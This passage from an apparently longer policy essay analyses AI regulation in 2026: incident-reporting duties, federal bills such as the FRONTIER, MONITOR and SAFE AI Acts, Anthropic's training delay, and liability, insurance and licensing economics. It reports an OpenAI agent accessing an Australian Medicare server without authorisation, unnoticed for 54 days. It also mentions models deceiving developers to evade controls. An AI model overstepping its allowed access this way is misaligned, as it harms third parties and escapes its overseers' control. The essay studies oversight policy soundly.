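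If OpenAI had owed a report from the day it recorded the incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 27, two weeks before the email, and New York's 72-hour deadline on August 15, almost four weeks before it. Either deadline would have shortened the delay, but neither would have affected the first 54 days, when OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the breach. It found the breach only by looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A duty to monitor agents while they work would have done more to shorten that part of the delay.

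SB 53 was already in force in June, but OpenAI probably didn't have to report the incident to California. The law mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that reads health statistics on somebody else's server doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Developers also send their reports under the law to the state's emergency office, not to the victim.

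A more useful duty would apply to any unauthorised access, whether or not it caused harm, and would require the developer to tell the victim directly. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Services Australia took about 36 hours to see the message, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. A named contact in each government, reachable at any hour, would have been a simple way to avoid the delay.

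The obvious drawback of a broader duty is the number of reports. If companies had to report every odd action by an agent, officials could easily miss the serious ones. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes sorting incident reports as one of California's main practical problems, but it also says the state should make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Unauthorised access to a government computer is a narrow enough category that companies could be required to report it without overwhelming officials.

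OpenAI has since announced its own framework for investigating and disclosing such cases. That is welcome, though the company can change it at will. The Australian government plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027.

### Approval without a statute

By then the US federal government had begun to influence which models companies released, though no law required its approval. In 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites a July 8 Axios report that the Trump administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The think tank argues that this made government approval a practice, even if OpenAI had agreed to it voluntarily.

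Senators asked in August what legal authority the administration would rely on for such restrictions and which officials decide (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). These questions are reasonable even for someone who wants stricter rules. A company can read the reasons for a formal decision and appeal it, but a request is much harder to appeal. Officials could also treat political allies more gently than critics.

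The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has since gone further by giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Three federal proposals

Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the bill would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, even one that a company used only internally, but would also have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong analysis, describes a 72-hour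 reporting duty that could apply even if nobody had been harmed. Such a duty could have covered the Medicare breach.

None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

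Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* criticised the draft's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold is close to the one in SB 53, but as the Medicare case shows, a law built around it can miss early warnings.

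By December 4 there were three main proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
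| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Every advanced model needs approval first | Models must meet federal standards; government can block them |
| Status on December 4 | Revised bill, not law | Announced December 3, not law | Discussion draft released December 2 |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, which is a large change from the July and September texts. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

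The MONITOR Act is the clearest case of prior approval. It would turn the administration's informal practice into a licence required by law. However, a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, which was internal. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well, which fits how companies now rely on their most advanced models long before customers see them.

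The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and a developer could not avoid this just by saying that its agent had acted on its own. Under existing law, liability often depends on intention or carelessness. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, but hacking laws usually punish people who intend to break in, and nobody seems to have told the agent to do that. A negligence claim would require proof that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care.

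Such a claim would still have been worth little in the Medicare case, since the victim probably lost only what it spent investigating the breach and moving the data. Australia's security agencies also had not detected the break-in, so until September the country didn't know it had anything to sue over. Liability for what an agent does to strangers will therefore work poorly without a duty to tell them what happened.

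The SAFE AI Act's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They consider the timetable the draft's biggest problem. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Even if the president signed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

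That is optimistic, because a bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January has to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the chances of a strong bill, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### Anthropic's training delay

While Congress was considering limits on the speed of AI development, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

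None of the four laws in force or about to take effect would have required the delay. They require a framework, a report or an audit, and only the EU's AI Office could order something similar for a particular model. Anthropic also gave up more by delaying than OpenAI did by sending its late email to Services Australia, and it acted before anyone outside the company had been harmed.

The delay was still a modest step. Smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The six extra weeks of security work could bring a larger benefit if they prevent a theft of the model or an incident like the one in Australia. Outsiders cannot check this unless Anthropic publishes what it changed.

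Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. If it added a rule about such delays to its published framework, California could penalise it for breaking the rule, but the company could change the framework first. In February it cited competition as a reason for abandoning its earlier promise to stop, and its rivals have not promised to wait this time. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth could apply to all of these companies at once.

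## Would liability or mandates make AI developers safer?

The SAFE AI Act would combine a mandate with liability, the two kinds of pressure that platforms have faced. Long before chatbots existed, economists were studying when each approach reduces accidents. The platform cases offer a rough test of their theory.

### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine which approach works better.

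| Condition | Liability works better if | Large social media companies | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the regulator | They do, as Meta's internal research showed | They do, but nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe well |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | Yes, for the harms in court so far | Yes for ordinary accidents, no for a catastrophe |
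| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims will probably sue | Low for decades, because of Section 230 | Low if victims don't know what happened |
| Administrative cost | Checking every company would be expensive | A few very large services, thousands of small ones | Few companies to check |

The cost condition usually favours liability. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) points out that a regulator ordinarily checks compliance whether or not anyone has been hurt, while a court acts only once somebody sues.

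Shavell's conditions fit the platform cases fairly well. A child who sees pornography rarely has an injury to sue over, and a small foreign site may own nothing that a court can seize. Mandates should work better in these cases, and most of the adult services Ofcom investigated did add age checks or block UK visitors, even though Ofcom has collected only about 2% of its fines. Meta is rich and kept detailed research on its users, so liability should work on Meta, and it did once the states found claims that Section 230 didn't block. Before that, liability was nearly useless because lawsuits were so unlikely to succeed.

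Shavell argued in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. In his model, regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability is too weak because some companies escape lawsuits or can't pay. Regulation sets a minimum safety standard, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to deal with dangers the regulator doesn't know about.

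### A safeguard worth buying that the company declines

An example with invented numbers shows why the ability to pay matters so much for AI. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion and its new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safeguard costing $300 million would remove the risk.

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | 0.1% × $1 trillion | $1 billion |
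| Expected liability, at most | 0.1% × $100 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | | $300 million |

Buying the safeguard would gain society $700 million on average but lose the company $200 million, so the company won't buy it if it cares only about money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The owners can't lose more than the utility is worth, so they treat any larger disaster as a $100 million loss.

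In the example, a company worth more than $300 billion would buy the safeguard, and some developers are worth more than that. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. A company of that size would face up to $965 million in expected liability and should buy the safeguard without any new law.

But this depends on its managers believing the risk is 0.1%. If they thought it was 0.02%, they would expect to lose only $193 million and would decline. Victims would also recover much less than $965 billion, because most of a young company's market value comes from expected future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out.

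### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He wrote in Noema that a company already certain to go bankrupt has no financial reason to care how much more harm it does. Weil would therefore have courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the same danger, so that companies pay for part of the catastrophic risk before a disaster happens.

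Suppose the weakness in the $100 billion company's model also has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's computers. Ordinary liability leaves $900 million of the expected catastrophic harm unpaid. A court could make up for this by adding $9 billion in punitive damages to the hospital's compensation. The company could pay that amount, unlike a trillion-dollar award, and the 10% chance of owing it would raise the company's expected liability by about $900 million. It would then buy the $300 million safeguard.

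American law doesn't currently allow this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* lists two obstacles: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. In 2003 the Supreme Court also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 900 times the compensation.

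The company could also spend $50 million on a filter that prevents the hospital accident but does nothing about the catastrophe. It would then avoid the punitive damages, and the public would lose a warning. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answers that the damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

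That is the right principle, but a court applying it would have to estimate the connection between a hospital's computers and a disaster that has never happened. To do this reliably, the court would need to know about as much as a good regulator. Liability is attractive largely because courts don't usually need that knowledge, so Weil's proposal loses part of liability's advantage.

The legal scholars van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law, the law of civil injuries, should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for those risks.

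### Strict liability and the right to sue

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the person responsible pays for injuries even after taking reasonable precautions. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) similarly argues for shifting the risk from society to companies that seek vast revenues. Strict liability would help the victim of a rogue AI agent, who would otherwise have to show what the developer did wrong during months of training.

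But Shavell's work suggests that when a company can't pay for all the harm, a negligence rule can give it a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability. If the company in the example spent $80 million on a cheaper safeguard that halves the risk, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm.

- Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts the company's expected payment from $100 million to $50 million. It saves less than the safeguard costs, so the company declines.
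- Under a negligence rule that treats this safeguard as reasonable care, a company that buys it owes nothing even if the disaster happens. It saves the full $100 million, so it buys.

The negligence rule works only if courts can tell what reasonable care is. For new AI systems they often can't, which strengthens the case for strict liability. Published safety standards from a regulator would make the negligence rule more useful, which is one practical way a mandate can improve liability.

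Lawmakers have mostly worked on the more basic problem of getting a case into court. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The EU proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

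A law for third parties makes sense because, unlike many customers, they never accepted the developer's terms of service. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes how companies selling AI legal advice use their contracts to limit what users can claim. The paper also warns that relying on liability alone can make companies too cautious about new technology. Craigslist's closure of its personals section after Congress passed FOSTA shows how that can happen.

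### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a company pay for risks that exceed its own assets. For the company in the example, a fair premium to cover the full $1 trillion would be $1 billion without the $300 million safeguard and nothing with it. If the company had to buy this insurance, it would buy the safeguard. Without a requirement, it wouldn't buy that much insurance, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses its owners would never bear.

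Compulsory insurance makes a company more careful only if the insurer can see what precautions the company takes. Shavell finds in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that a compulsory policy can otherwise weaken the incentive to be careful, since the premium stays the same whatever the company does. An AI insurer could check whether a developer had installed a filter, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer had trained the model carefully.

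The larger problem is that nobody sells $1 trillion of cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the practical limit at about $20 billion for one company, which would leave 98% of the example's harm uninsured. It adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts and critical infrastructure failures, two of the ways an AI catastrophe might happen.

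Insurers are also retreating from smaller AI risks. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity. The company's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build an AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses will keep adopting AI.

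Trout still favours compulsory insurance, but only for catastrophic risks and a few large developers. He would have a single specialised insurer cover them all, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, and would not let them insure themselves through a subsidiary. Trout thinks the largest companies could already pay a $20 billion claim, so he expects insurance to help by correcting other problems, such as founders' overconfidence and the race for customers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it didn't fund the research.

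An insurer that inspected every major developer might spread good safety practices even if it could never pay for the worst disaster. Critics of relying on insurers to improve safety, whom Trout cites, argue that insurers have often underpriced risks to win customers and have encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information.

### Licensing

A licence requirement doesn't depend on a company's wealth or on anyone suing it. In the example, the regulator would not approve the model until the company bought the $300 million safeguard. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime of this kind.

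The weakness of this approach is that the regulator may misjudge the risk or the safeguard. If the true chance of disaster were 0.01%, the expected harm would be $100 million, less than the $200 million the regulator had forced the company to spend. If the safeguard didn't work, the licence would give people false confidence. Developers currently have most of the relevant expertise, so a regulator would need their help to write good rules, even though developers have an obvious interest in what those rules require.

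In the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei also proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and a slower pace for all frontier AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Hashim thought Anthropic's earlier draft bill seemed to put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

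Their suspicion is reasonable, but it also supports Amodei's third element, because a government with its own evaluators inside the companies would rely less on what chief executives tell it.

### Compliance on paper

Mandates can also add paperwork without improving safety. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 US federal court opinions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of policies and complaint procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. An employer could therefore gain legal protection from a procedure that did little for its workers.

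*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined diversity efforts at 708 American workplaces. Diversity training for managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Employers made more progress when they made particular people or committees responsible for diversity.

Requiring companies to write safety plans sometimes works. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied 14 states that required factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals but let them choose the goals and methods. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere. One likely reason is that they already had to publish the quantities they released, so neighbours and officials could compare the plan with the result.

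Under California's SB 53, each developer likewise writes its own safety plan. But AI safety has no accepted measure comparable to pounds of toxic waste, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a plan works. Companies' reports can then omit evidence about how well their safety measures work, as the European risk assessments did when they left out how few teenagers used Meta's and TikTok's safety tools.

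An auditor could ask an AI developer for more useful figures, such as the share of attempted attacks its safeguards stopped, or how many days it took to notice that an agent had broken into another organisation's computers. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days. That figure is better evidence of the quality of its monitoring than a long description of its policies would be.

### Where the platform record carries over

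The strongest parallel between platforms and AI developers is that both can reverse voluntary safety work. Twitter and Meta did so, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already loosened some of their promises, citing competition.

Amodei has a more hopeful view of competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that rivals then take more interest in those practices. This probably helps while skilled staff are scarce. But Facebook's employees couldn't get one post removed by walking out, and they would have had even less influence if the company had wanted to cut jobs.

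Internal documents should matter at least as much in lawsuits over AI as they did in those over social media. Frontier developers constantly test their models and record what goes wrong, so plaintiffs would have many records to request. But a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to run a test whose result could be used against it. Prodigy faced a similar problem in 1995, when its efforts to screen posts made it liable for the ones it missed. A legal duty to run particular tests and keep the results would prevent developers from skipping those tests to avoid creating evidence.

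Named victims also helped turn general worries about technology into action, as in the Raines' lawsuit and the outcry over Grok. When one family can't continue, state attorneys general have the money and legal powers to do so, as they did against Meta and are now doing against OpenAI. Chatbot users can describe what happened to them, so the combination of named victims and state attorneys general could work about as well for chatbots as it did for social media.

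### Where frontier AI differs

The comparison is much weaker for catastrophic risks. Platforms cause harms that are individually small and very common, so regulators can try a rule, measure the result and change course, as Australia is doing with its minimum age. A government whose first rules failed to prevent an engineered pandemic could not correct them in the same way. Victims of a rare disaster also can't sue until it happens, so years without a lawsuit would be weak evidence that a developer was being careful.

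Safety is also harder to measure than age. NIST can test an age-estimation algorithm on millions of photographs of people whose ages are known and count the mistakes. A developer can count how often a model helps with a dangerous request in a test, but it can't list every request people will make or every situation an agent will face. A mandate that models be "safe" would leave most of the difficult decisions to whoever designs the tests.

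The small number of frontier developers makes regulation easier in some respects. Ofcom has to find the owners of obscure pornography sites around the world, while an AI regulator could put evaluators in every major American developer. But a government that depends on a few companies may hesitate to punish them. Trout raises the possibility that the industry could become too big to fail, and a company that expects a bailout has less reason to avoid a disaster.

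Developers also lose control of a model when they publish its weights. TikTok could withdraw its rewards programme from the whole EU at once, but a developer can't recall the copies of a model that people have downloaded, and some of those people will remove its safeguards. A lawsuit could still make the developer pay, but it couldn't make those copies safer. This is a good argument for requiring approval before the release of any downloadable model that could do catastrophic harm.

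Competition between countries is the hardest difference to deal with. Amodei opposes stopping development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. British age checks sent some visitors to sites that ignored the law, and strict AI rules in one country could similarly help developers elsewhere. Governments can reduce this effect by applying their rules to every company that sells in their market, as the EU did when it fined two Chinese marketplaces. But a hacker anywhere can use a foreign model to harm people in a country where it isn't sold. Reducing that risk would take an agreement between governments, which platform regulators have mostly not needed.
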